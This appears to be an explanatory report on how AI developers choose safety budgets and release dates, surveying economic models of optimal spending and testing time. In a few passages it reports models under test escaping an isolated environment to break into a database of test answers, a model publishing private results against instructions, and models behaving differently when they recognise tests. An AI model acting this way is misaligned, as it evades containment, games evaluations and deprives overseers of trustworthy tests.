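# How AI developers decide what to spend on safety and when to release models

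## The two decisions and why their right level cannot be checked

AI developers are companies that train large computer models to write, program, answer questions and carry out tasks. Two of the largest are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. These companies repeatedly have to decide how much to spend on safety and when a new model is safe enough for people to use. Both decisions are hardest for frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far, because nobody has yet seen what such a model does in wide use.

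### What a developer divides

Safety spending is the money, staff and compute that a developer uses, and the delay it accepts, to reduce the harm a model may do. Compute is the processing capacity used to train, test and run models. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic told investors in the draft prospectus for its share sale that safety research competes with model development for finite compute, money and skilled researchers. For example, a researcher who spends a month looking for ways to trick a model into helping with a cyberattack cannot spend that month making the next model better at mathematics.

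Compute is probably the least flexible of these resources. Anthropic has to book much of its capacity years ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use (*What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, The Indian Express, 2026). The total is therefore more or less fixed within any month, so an hour of chip time for safety work has to come out of either capability research (work to make models more able) or running finished models for customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal to slow AI progress by moving compute between uses, gives two made-up company disclosures to show the range. In one, capability research takes 66% of compute. In the other, it takes 20%, and serving customers takes 51%.

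A developer's compute budget can include safety work under research, training and inference (running a trained model). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers the compute that five leading developers use for each of these. Experiments on how models deceive people are research, teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests is training, and monitoring what a model does is mostly inference. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

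When a developer chooses a release date, it also chooses how much to spend on safety, because it gives up some revenue if it holds a finished model back for another month of tests. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic, in its draft prospectus, described new models as a source of usage and revenue, and a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as necessary to stay competitive.

### The gates from training to release

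OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. For the question of timing, a slightly finer division into four gates is useful: the start of training, internal deployment, limited access and general release.

At the start of training, a developer commits a large block of compute to a model whose abilities it can only estimate. OpenAI has come to favour more safety work before this point. Its *Preparedness Framework* is its written policy on which capabilities require which safeguards before it proceeds. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. It requires safeguards during development only at the more severe "Critical" level, where they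 apply whatever its plans for release. By September 2026, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documents should come before the continuation of any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. A developer could therefore have to stop a run already under way. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged how hard it is to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

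Internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff before or instead of public release, can cause harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, after which the company paused access. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the model had, among other things, published test results on the open internet despite instructions to keep them private. Models can also harm outsiders earlier, during testing. In the same week of July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test, with their guardrails off, had escaped an isolated environment and broken into a database that held the answers to the test. The database belonged to Hugging Face, a company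 that hosts AI tools.

With limited access, the developer lets a small number of outsiders use the model. OpenAI started with private betas for GPT-3, which it opened to selected developers and researchers in 2020, and for the later InstructGPT models. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* argues that the company could learn about misuse at small scale before it launched at large scale. However, a small group of users is less likely to encounter a rare failure.

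General release opens the model to the public. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company decides whether to release a model. Staff run tests that stand in for dangerous abilities they cannot measure directly, and compare the results with a scale of risk tiers. They then judge the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. If OpenAI considers this risk acceptable, it documents why and may deploy the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Developers usually publish a system card around the time of release, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

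On paper, then, the evidence at each gate determines the date. The date can also determine the evidence. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of New York Times reporting, two employees warned OpenAI executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. (A spokesperson said that OpenAI takes security concerns seriously.)

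### Why nobody can verify the level

If a developer puts a tenth of its research compute into safety and tests each model for six weeks, judging whether those amounts are right requires knowing how much harm they prevented and how much slightly more or less would have prevented. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to prepare, found no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk before release. Waiting for the outcome does not solve the problem either.

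One reason is that the worst harms are rare. The severe risks in OpenAI's governance framework include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Suppose such a disaster has a constant yearly hazard rate *h*, the probability that it happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. The probability of *n* years in a row without one is then (1 − *h*)^*n*. If the true risk is 2% a year, the probability of five years without a disaster is 0.98^5, or about 90%. If the risk is 10% a year, the probability is 0.90^5, or about 59%. So a developer that runs five times the risk will probably still have a clean record after five years.

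Such a record should change an observer's opinion only a little. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would put the probability of the lower one at about 60% after five quiet years. The chance of an unbroken quiet spell falls below 5% only after 29 years at the higher rate and 149 years at the lower. These figures also assume a constant rate, which makes the record look more informative than it is, because developers replace their models many times in five years and the quiet years are mostly evidence about models that nobody uses any more.

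A disaster would be stronger evidence, though still not conclusive, because even a careful developer can be unlucky. If the risk of disaster is 2% a year, a developer has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one in five years; if the risk is 10% a year, the chance is about 41%. Smaller incidents are more frequent and provide some information. OpenAI could learn from the Hugging Face break-in that its containment was too weak, but not how much stronger it needed to be.

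Developers also cannot see what would have happened had they chosen differently. If a developer delays a model by two months and nothing bad happens, either the delay averted a harm or there was no harm to avert, and the record looks the same in both cases. Too little safety work is therefore easier to detect than too much, because it sometimes leads to an incident, while nothing proves that extra spending or delay was needless. Comparing companies helps little because there are so few of them and they differ in much besides their caution.

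It is also unclear what counts as safety spending. OpenAI's early account listed fine-tuning models to follow instructions better as an area of safety investment. This makes a model less likely to do something its user did not want, but it also makes the model a better product. Anthropic met the same difficulty when it reported that safety took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week of July 2026. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, and called the figure conservative for that reason. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offered the allocation of compute as one of three measures the public could use to follow AI development. The usefulness of this measure depends on how one separates safety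 work from capability work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define capability work and concluded that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect metric. They preferred to err on the side of calling work "capabilities", which suits their aim of slowing progress but would understate a company's safety effort.

Tests of a model cannot yet measure its danger reliably enough for developers to judge these decisions without waiting for disasters. In mature safety-critical industries, systems often have to meet quantified reliability thresholds, but Bengio and colleagues found that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. A search that finds no risk does not establish that the risk is low, because the result depends on who searches,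 for how many rounds and with what tools. OpenAI accordingly treats a one-time measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what it may do in real use, and describes the final determination as a "holistic judgment".

Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and may behave differently when they recognise a test. According to Eastern Eye, Anthropic warned investors of this in its draft prospectus, calling it "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This is a worse problem than random measurement error, which more testing averages out. More testing does not help if a model behaves well in every test because it recognises that it is being tested.

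Some parts of a safety effort can be checked, even though the right level of safety spending or waiting cannot. Help Net Security reported that in August 2026 OpenAI set a goal of raising an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing a concern. The company can time its own alerts, but it cannot establish that 30 minutes is the right target, or that the engineers who built the system would not have prevented more harm by working on something else.

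### Four explanations and what each predicts

Developers nevertheless settle on some level. The economics of market failure would suggest that this level is too low for society, but that is a separate question from what sets it. Four explanations of what sets it are plausible, and we would expect to see different things in the record under each.

A company may follow a fixed yardstick, a number set in advance that a decision must meet. People often call such a number a benchmark, but that word has two meanings. It can mean a spending ratio, such as a promise to give a certain share of compute to safety. In AI research it usually means a standardised test of a model, on which a score above some limit might trigger extra safeguards. Evidence about one is not evidence about the other, because a developer could keep to its ratio and still release a model that fails the test, or spend almost nothing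 on safety and pass. A published share of compute is a yardstick only if the company has to meet it in future, and Anthropic's 6% was a measurement of what it had already done.

Peer practice, meaning what rivals spend, test and publish, can guide a developer's own choices. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) read the company's prospectus as meaning that it would not slow frontier development on its own. But a company can copy only the practices it can see, and OpenAI has complained that it makes safety choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report. If developers do imitate one another, the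 imitation would probably show most in release dates and published policies, and least in internal budgets.

Cost-of-capital reasoning measures the cost of a delay or an outlay by the return investors require on the money it ties up. Thezvi put the yield on Anthropic's junior debt at around 8.5%. At that rate, every $10 billion tied up for six weeks costs about $98 million in financing, not counting lost sales, and shareholders generally expect a higher return than lenders. A developer that reasons this way would end a delay once another week costs more than the harm it expects that week to prevent, but only the cost of the delay has a market price.

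Incident response means that a company sets its level of safety effort in reaction to something that has gone wrong. Effort would then rise in steps, with long flat periods between them.

| Explanation | What one would observe in spending | What one would observe in timing | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed yardstick | The developer announces a share or sum beforehand and keeps to it as revenue and rivals change | Release follows a passed test, and the date slips when a model fails | The developer changes the number when it starts to bind |
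| Peer practice | Visible effort converges across companies; hidden budgets may not | Releases bunch together, and testing gets shorter after a rival's launch | Lasting differences in things that rivals can easily see |
| Cost-of-capital reasoning | Safety effort falls when financing or idle compute becomes dearer | Delays are shortest where a week's wait costs most | Long delays to the most valuable models, with no sign that anyone priced them |
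| Incident response | Effort jumps after an incident and changes little in between | Pauses and extra tests follow soon after harm | Large increases that come before any incident |

A single decision may fit more than one row. OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 followed the Hugging Face incident, which suggests incident response. But it also followed early evidence, reported by Help Net Security, that a coming model might reach the company's own "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which is a fixed yardstick. Anthropic said that its decision to delay the early training of new frontier models by six weeks had nothing to do with any safety incident, according to InfoCom. Dates alone cannot confirm or refute such a statement. Testing it requires a record of the reasons people gave at the time, or a case in which two of the explanations predict opposite decisions.

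## Economic models of how much to spend on safety

An economist would say that a developer should keep spending on safety until another dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar. The expected loss is the cost of a harm multiplied by its probability. If *L* is that cost, *z* the spending on safety and *p*(*z*) the probability of the harm at that level of spending, the best *z* is the one that minimizes *z* + *p*(*z*)*L*.

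The average return on safety spending can be misleading. Suppose a team's first $1 million prevents $8 million of expected loss and its second million prevents $500,000. The team has prevented more than $4 of expected loss for every dollar spent, but it should have stopped before spending all of the second million, which prevented less loss than it cost.

To apply the rule, a developer has to know how large the loss would be, how probable it is and how quickly spending lowers that probability. Nobody knows these things for frontier AI, so economists assume values for them in their models.

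### A ceiling from computer security

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, presents a well-known model of how much a company should spend to protect data against a breach. The company decides once, choosing the amount that minimises the sum of its spending and its expected loss. The model assumes that the possible loss is fixed, that each extra dollar reduces the probability of a breach by less than the one before, and that no amount of money makes a breach impossible. For two families of curves relating spending to breach probability under these assumptions, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss without protection.

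In one of the families, the probability of a breach is *v*/(*αz* + 1)^*β*. Here *v* is the probability without any spending, and *α* and *β* describe how well spending works. Suppose a breach would cost a company $100 million and has a 10% probability, so the expected loss is $10 million, and the first $1 million of protection halves the probability (*α* = 1 per million dollars, *β* = 1). The sum of spending and expected loss is lowest when the company spends √10 − 1 million dollars, or about $2.16 million, which leaves a 3.2% chance of a breach. That sum falls from $10 million to $5.3 million. If the company spent $5 million instead, it would pay $2.84 million more to prevent another $1.5 million of expected loss.

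In this example the best amount is 22% of the expected loss. The highest possible share in this family is (*β*/(*β* + 1))^(*β*+1), which is 25% when *β* is 1 and approaches 37% as *β* grows.

The 37% is a maximum, and the right amount can be much lower. If halving the probability cost $10 million, the company in the example should spend nothing. The maximum also depends on how risk falls as spending rises. If every dollar removed the same amount of risk until $9 million had removed all of it, the company should spend $9 million, or 90% of the expected loss. Other safeguards may be worth little until they are nearly complete. This is perhaps true of a sealed environment for testing a dangerous model, because the model could escape through a single hole.

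### Jones's calculation for a whole society

*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins by comparing the risk that AI kills everyone with the Covid-19 pandemic. Covid-19 had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP to limit the deaths. If AI is at least as dangerous over the next decade, a comparable effort might be worthwhile. Jones acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount.

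The value of a statistical life is a firmer basis for deciding how much to spend. Regulators infer it from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death, which is about the figure US government agencies use. At this rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or roughly 6% of GDP. This is the most that society should pay to remove the whole risk if future generations are not counted.

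How much society should actually pay depends on how well the money works. In Jones's model, people choose what share of their income to spend on reducing a single risk of extinction that arrives at the end of a period, normally ten years. The risk that remains after spending *x* is

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀*e*^(−*αx*)

where *δ*₀ is the risk without any spending, *φ* is the part of it that money can remove, and *α* is the effectiveness of spending. In the baseline, the starting risk is 1% and money can remove half of it. If society spent an entire year's GDP, it would eliminate half of that removable part.

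The best share of income, divided by the share left for consumption, equals the effectiveness of spending times the risk times the value of life. Using cautious round numbers, Jones multiplied 0.01 (a 1% rise in spending lowers the risk by 0.01%) by a 1% risk and by 180, the value of an average American's remaining life in years of consumption. The result is 1.8% of GDP. The full model gives much larger shares:

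| Change from the baseline | Optimal share of GDP per year, as published |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Life valued at $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| Risk arrives after 5 years instead of 10 | 16.9% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count, as a group the size of today's population | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, such as a starting risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal safety spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

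However, these shares appear too high for the model's own inputs. Removing a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person, or about 12% of GDP a year for ten years. The baseline optimum of 15.8% is more than that, even though spending can remove at most half of the risk. The cause seems to be that the equation in the January 2025 draft weighs only one year's payment against the value of people's lives, although they pay every year for ten years.

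The baseline result no longer holds if one counts all ten payments. Spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000. Even the first dollar prevents less than 50 cents of expected loss, so the best amount to spend is zero. The corrected equation gives 15.8% only when the starting risk is 10%, and 8.3% when it is 5%. Some spending, about 5% of GDP, is also worthwhile if future people get the weight they have in the last row of the table.

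Much of Jones's conclusion can still hold after this correction, but it needs a stronger premise. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Someone who accepts those estimates still has reason to spend several percent of GDP, but at the 1% risk that Jones chose as a conservative baseline, that much spending is justified only if it reduces risk more than Jones assumed or if the welfare of future generations is included.

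### How much risk faster growth could justify

Jones assumed that companies will develop AI and asked how much society should spend to make it safer. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) asked what risk would be too high to accept. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) They imagined a benevolent planner who can keep humans in charge of an economy that grows by 1.75% a year, or let AI take over the economy's important decisions. The AI may make the economy grow by 30% a year, or it may have the wrong goals and kill everyone immediately.

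The answer depends almost entirely on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people become richer. With future welfare discounted at 3% a year, a planner with a risk aversion of 1 would accept a 45% chance of extinction. At 1.5 the planner would accept 0.28%, and at 2 only about 0.001%. (The paper's text prints the 0.28% as 0.0028%, but its table gives the probability as 0.0028.)

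The acceptable risk falls so steeply because welfare from consumption has an upper limit when risk aversion is above 1. At a risk aversion of 1.5, people without the AI boom already have 99.7% of the welfare they would have with it, so the planner would accept at most a 0.3% risk of extinction to get the rest. At 0.7, welfare has no upper limit, and in the same case the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most studies of individual behaviour find them.

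Jones used a risk aversion of 2. At that value, Growiec and Prettner's planner would refuse to build a technology with a 1% risk of extinction, whereas in Jones's model, society builds it and then decides how much to spend on precautions. A safety budget may therefore be optimal if development is certain, even though the project should not go ahead. Growiec and Prettner also expect the choice to be made by a few political leaders and chief executives rather than by society's preferences, and think these people are unusually willing to take existential risks.

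### Dividing one laboratory's compute

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models safety spending as a share of a laboratory's compute rather than of GDP. The laboratory initially allocates 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and this split can change. The model covers an 18-month "takeoff period" in which AI progresses from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. Total compute doubles every six months.

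The monthly hazard rate has two sources. One is the use of a model at a given capability level, which adds risk for as long as the laboratory stays at that level. The other is each step up in capability, which adds risk however long the step takes. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, and the laboratory's total hazard rate is multiplied by *e*^(−*S*), so adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard from then on. Half of the normal rate of learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

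In Gan's model, a regulator sets limits on how much service customers may lose and how far the laboratory may fall behind its original schedule (12 months), then looks for the split of compute that minimises risk within those limits. The model therefore does not determine how much to spend. In the main case, customers may lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. If the laboratory takes compute only from customers and keeps the shares constant over time, safety's share can rise to 14.8% while customers' share falls to 35.2%. This reduces the modelled probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%.

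Changing when the safety work is done reduces the probability of catastrophe further, at no extra cost to customers. In the best schedule that Gan tested, safety work gets more than a third of all compute at the start, and its share is back to 5% by the halfway point in capability. This reduces the probability of catastrophe to 51%, from 75% without extra safety work. If the risk without extra safety work is 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%.

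Early safety spending reduces risk more for two reasons. What the laboratory learns in the first months protects it for the rest of the period, and three-quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of capability development. Customers also lose less from early safety spending, because the models are weaker then and there is less compute to serve customers with. This result depends on some of Gan's assumptions, particularly that the danger ends with the takeoff period and that safety learning depends on the share of compute spent on it rather than the amount. In earlier growth models, by contrast, societies should shift resources towards safety as they get richer, because extra consumption is then worth less to them.

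Larger sacrifices bring diminishing returns. The best tested schedules that take compute only from customers lower the risk to 36% with a budget of 34.5% of customer services, and to 30% with a budget of 69.1%. That last 34.6% removes six percentage points of risk, compared with 24 for the first 11.5%.

It is less clear whether the compute for extra safety should come from capability research or from customers. Taking it from research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each dangerous level. At the split Gan examined, a unit of compute taken from research removes 25% more hazard than a unit taken from customers. But slower research also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that will be freed when research is finished. If customers can use all of that compute immediately, the compute for extra safety should come from them.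 If they can use none of it, some should come from research as well, and the best constant split becomes 41% research, 14% safety and 45% customers. The answer changes from one to the other when customers' share after the takeoff period crosses 63.5%.

This also depends on the starting split of compute. If capability research uses more than about 64%, slowing it causes so little delay that research should contribute in either case. Gan argues from Anthropic's accounts for early 2026 that the company was above this threshold, although the accounts group research with free users and the company's internal use.

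### Committing to a share in advance

Gan also tested a policy in which the regulator must choose a constant split before it knows how safety research works. Gan considered 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive safety work is, whether its lessons carry over to stronger models, and whether it also advances capabilities. Under each possibility, a split may perform worse than the one the regulator would have chosen had it known the truth. The regulator chooses the split whose largest shortfall across the 13 possibilities is smallest.

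In the ten cases where safety work does not advance capabilities, choosing without knowing the right level of safety spending raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points over the best informed choice. A developer that cannot verify the right level might therefore do reasonably well by spending a fixed share on safety, because the same constant split is close to the best one across a wide range of beliefs about how safety research works.

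This finding has two important limits. First, Gan compared the fixed share only with other constant shares, and the front-loaded schedule beats the best of those by almost seven points in the main case. Second, the loss from ignorance is much larger, up to 5.9 points in the main case, if safety work sometimes makes models more capable too. Customers give up less for such work because it speeds up progress, so a regulator that knew this could have required more safety work. Westover and Sheffield found that safety work and capabilities work are often hard to tell apart.

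Gan assumed the inputs to this model rather than measuring them. The 75% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the same example, the group judged that stricter safety rules could lower the risk to 40%. Gan interpreted this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause and used it to set the productivity of safety research. The fall from 75% to 51% therefore follows from these judgments and is not evidence of how well real safety research works.

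### What is profitable and what is best for society

In the models by Jones, Growiec and Prettner, and Gan, a decision-maker chooses on behalf of society. A company, however, pays for all of its own safety work but would bear only part of the harm that this work prevents. In the data-breach example, a company that bore the whole loss would spend $2.16 million on safety. If three-quarters of the loss fell on other people, it would spend about $580,000, and if nine-tenths did, it would spend nothing. Jones thinks AI laboratories impose "huge externalities" of this kind, and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

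Competition can narrow or widen the gap. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it for a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency suffers the damage to its reputation or pays a fine. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such accidents by collecting more data and training the model further. The probability of an accident falls as the amount of safety data grows, following one of the curves that Gordon and Loeb used.

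Competition makes agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its rivals, which benefits the agency but not the industry as a whole. If five agencies offer moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and *β* is 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that each agency aims for a level of safety about 53% higher than the one that would maximise their joint profit.

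Competition can also lower investment, because each agency sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents. With five agencies instead of two, and the same similarity and *β*, each aims for a level about 17% lower. Making the services more similar reduces investment at first, but increases it once they are close substitutes. So competition can push companies above the safety level that is best for their industry and still leave them with less safety than they would have with fewer competitors.

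The provider, the closest equivalent to a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, may invest too little in safety. Its safety work benefits every agency, but it negotiates fees with each one separately and captures only part of that benefit. The agencies might all be better off if they paid the provider to do more, but no single agency has enough reason to. As the number of agencies grows, the provider gains more from safety work and may eventually do so much that the agencies do none themselves. Tsoy argues that adding rival providers would reduce fees without changing safety investment, as long as customers find it hard to switch.

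"Market welfare" in this model means profits plus what consumers gain from buying the services, excluding the harm that accidents do to them. Even by this measure, the five agencies in the example invest about 3% too little, although they would invest too much if their services were much more alike. When Tsoy included the harm to consumers in an appendix, the best level of investment did not always rise, because safer models lower costs, which leads to more use and potentially more accidents.

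Tsoy also excluded catastrophic risks. A developer cares about accidents because customers notice them and regulators fine it for them. Human extinction would leave no customers to lose, and a smaller disaster could cost far more than the developer could pay. The finding that competition raises safety investment should therefore apply more to toxic or unreliable answers than to the severe harms that developers' safety frameworks address.

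### Which unknowns matter most

In Growiec and Prettner's model, the acceptable risk depends far more on risk aversion than on the economic forecast. Increasing risk aversion from 1 to 2 divides the acceptable risk by about 40,000 in the case described above. At a risk aversion of 1.5, increasing the growth that AI brings from 5% to 40% a year only raises the acceptable risk from 0.11% to 0.30%. Better forecasts of AI's economic benefits would therefore do little to determine how much risk is acceptable.

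The most important unknowns in setting a safety budget are the probability of disaster and the effectiveness of spending. If ten years of costs are counted and Jones's other baseline inputs are unchanged, no spending is worthwhile until the starting risk reaches about 2.4%. Published estimates fall well below and well above that threshold. Growiec and Prettner list 0.38% for a group of "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction) and about 50% for the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. If spending a year's GDP removed 99% of the removable risk instead of half, the threshold would drop to about 0.36%, and a little spending would be worthwhile even at the superforecasters' estimate. A developer could therefore use published estimates to defend spending nothing or spending a great deal.

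In Gan's model, lowering the initial probability of catastrophe from 75% to 25% does not change who should give up compute for safety. That depends more on how much customers value additional compute when they already have plenty. In the main case, the value customers get from compute grows with its square root, and all the extra compute for safety comes from customers' share if they can use the compute that research later frees. If the value levels off faster, growing with the fourth root, the laboratory should also cut research from 50% of compute to 38%.

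Developers can measure some of what they would need to apply such a model, including how much compute they use for research and for customers, and their models' capabilities. According to Gan, a test of the model would also require the rate at which particular safety work reduces the assessed hazard. No developer has a way to measure this rate, which is the slope of *p*(*z*) that the rule about the last dollar depends on.

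## Economic models of how long to wait before release

After training a model, a developer has to decide how many weeks to test it before release. Software companies have long faced the same decision when testing for bugs. *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency* (Huang and Lyu, 2005) credits Okumoto and Goel as the first to analyze the release date in terms of costs and benefits. Their 1980 solution needs only small changes to apply to an AI model.

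### The best date for a single developer

Suppose each week of testing costs *c*, including lost sales. If the developer released the model today, it would cause a harm of size *L* with probability *p*. Testing lets the developer find and fix faults, so after *T* weeks the probability is only *pe*^(−*kT*), where *k* measures how quickly testing works. The total expected cost is

*cT* + *Lpe*^(−*kT*)

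This is lowest when another week of testing would cost exactly as much as the harm it prevents, which happens at

*T* = (1/*k*) ln(*kLp*/*c*)

If the result is negative, the developer should release the model immediately.

For example, suppose a week's delay costs $0.1 billion, the harm would cost $100 billion and has a 5% probability, and *k* is 0.2, so each week removes about 18% of the remaining risk. (These are round numbers, not any company's real cost of delay.) The best wait is about 11.5 weeks, which lowers the probability of harm to 0.5%. The total expected cost is then $1.65 billion, including $1.15 billion for the delay, compared with $5 billion for immediate release.

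The other $0.5 billion is the expected harm that remains at release. As long as some waiting is worthwhile, this remaining harm equals *c*/*k*, however dangerous the model was to begin with, so it rises with the cost of delay. If each week cost $0.2 billion, the developer should release after about 8 weeks, when the probability of harm is still 1%. A developer with a higher cost of capital would therefore release riskier models even if it followed the formula exactly. A developer that expects other people to bear most of the harm would also release riskier models. If only a tenth of the $100 billion fell on the company, its best choice would be to release immediately.

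The formula has the same form as the one for ordinary software, which Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009) restate in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*. In the software formula, *Lp* is the expected number of faults multiplied by the extra cost of fixing each one after release instead of before. A software company can estimate these quantities from its own records. Huang and Lyu note that fixing a fault usually costs about ten times as much after release as before, and they give fault counts for two real projects. Testers of a large database program removed 328 of the 358 faults eventually found, in 19 weeks. Testers of a command-and-control system removed 136 of 188 in 21 weeks. If the discoveries followed the simple curve above, the first team found about 12% of the remaining faults each week and the second about 6%.

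A frontier developer can count jailbreaks and other common failures in this way, but it has no such record for the disasters that would account for most of *L*, because they have not happened.

### How the inputs determine the answer

Small changes in the inputs can move the best date by months. In each row below, a week's delay costs $0.1 billion.

| Probability of harm (*p*) | Size of harm (*L*) | Speed of testing (*k*) | Best wait |
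|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $100 billion | 0.2 | None |
| 5% | $100 billion | 0.02 | None |
| 5% | $100 billion | 0.5 | 6.4 weeks |
| 5% | $100 billion | 0.2 | 11.5 weeks |
| 5% | $100 billion | 0.05 | 18.3 weeks |
| 5% | $1,000 billion | 0.2 | 23 weeks |
| 10% | $1,000 billion | 0.05 | 78 weeks |

When *k* is 0.2, making the harm ten times as likely or ten times as large adds 11.5 weeks. If testing barely reduces the risk (a low *k*), the developer gains little by waiting, and if testing works very quickly (a high *k*), it does not need to wait long, so the wait is longest at an intermediate *k*. With a 5% chance of a $100 billion harm, the longest wait is 18.4 weeks, and the delay costs 37% of the expected harm. Gordon and Loeb found the same ceiling for spending on computer security.

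A developer that cannot estimate *p*, *L* or *k* can therefore defend almost any release date from today to a year and a half away. It can also choose the date first and then pick an estimate that justifies it. Putting the probability of harm at about 1.7%, for example, would justify a release in six weeks, and a year without harm after the release would not prove that estimate wrong.

A developer that is unsure of *p* can still use the formula. Expected harm is proportional to *p*, so a developer that thinks 0.5% and 5% equally likely can use the average, 2.75%, and wait 8.5 weeks. Releasing immediately when the true probability is 5% costs $3.35 billion more than the best choice, while waiting 11.5 weeks when it is 0.5% costs only $0.7 billion more. This difference favours caution, but the developer still has to decide how likely each value of *p* is.

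### Waiting for information

The formula fixes the release date in advance, although the developer learns how dangerous the model is while testing it. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains a rule by the statisticians Dalal and Mallows under which a company instead decides repeatedly, as bug counts come in, whether to ship a program or keep testing. If a week of testing costs $50,000 and each bug caught before release saves $5,000, the company should keep testing as long as it expects to find more than ten bugs in the next week.

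Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Waiting to release a model has option value because the developer can still release it later, but often cannot undo harm the model causes after release.

In the earlier example, suppose the developer thinks the model is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 10% probability of causing the $100 billion harm. The average probability of harm is 5%, so without further information the developer should wait 11.5 weeks, at an expected cost of $1.65 billion. Now suppose it can find out in the first week which is true. It then releases a harmless model after that week and tests a dangerous one for 15 weeks in total. The average wait falls to 8 weeks and the expected cost falls to $1.05 billion, so the information is worth about $600 million.

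The information is worth nothing if it would not change when the developer releases the model. It is also worth little if a dangerous model would pass the test, for instance by detecting that it is being tested.

Some information about a technology's risks comes only from use. Gan contrasts two economic models of how society learns about these risks. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns as time passes and should adopt the technology gradually. In Joshua Gans's, society learns by using the technology, which generally favours faster adoption. Limited access is a compromise, because the developer can learn from use and still withdraw the AI model fairly easily.

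### When waiting has its own risks

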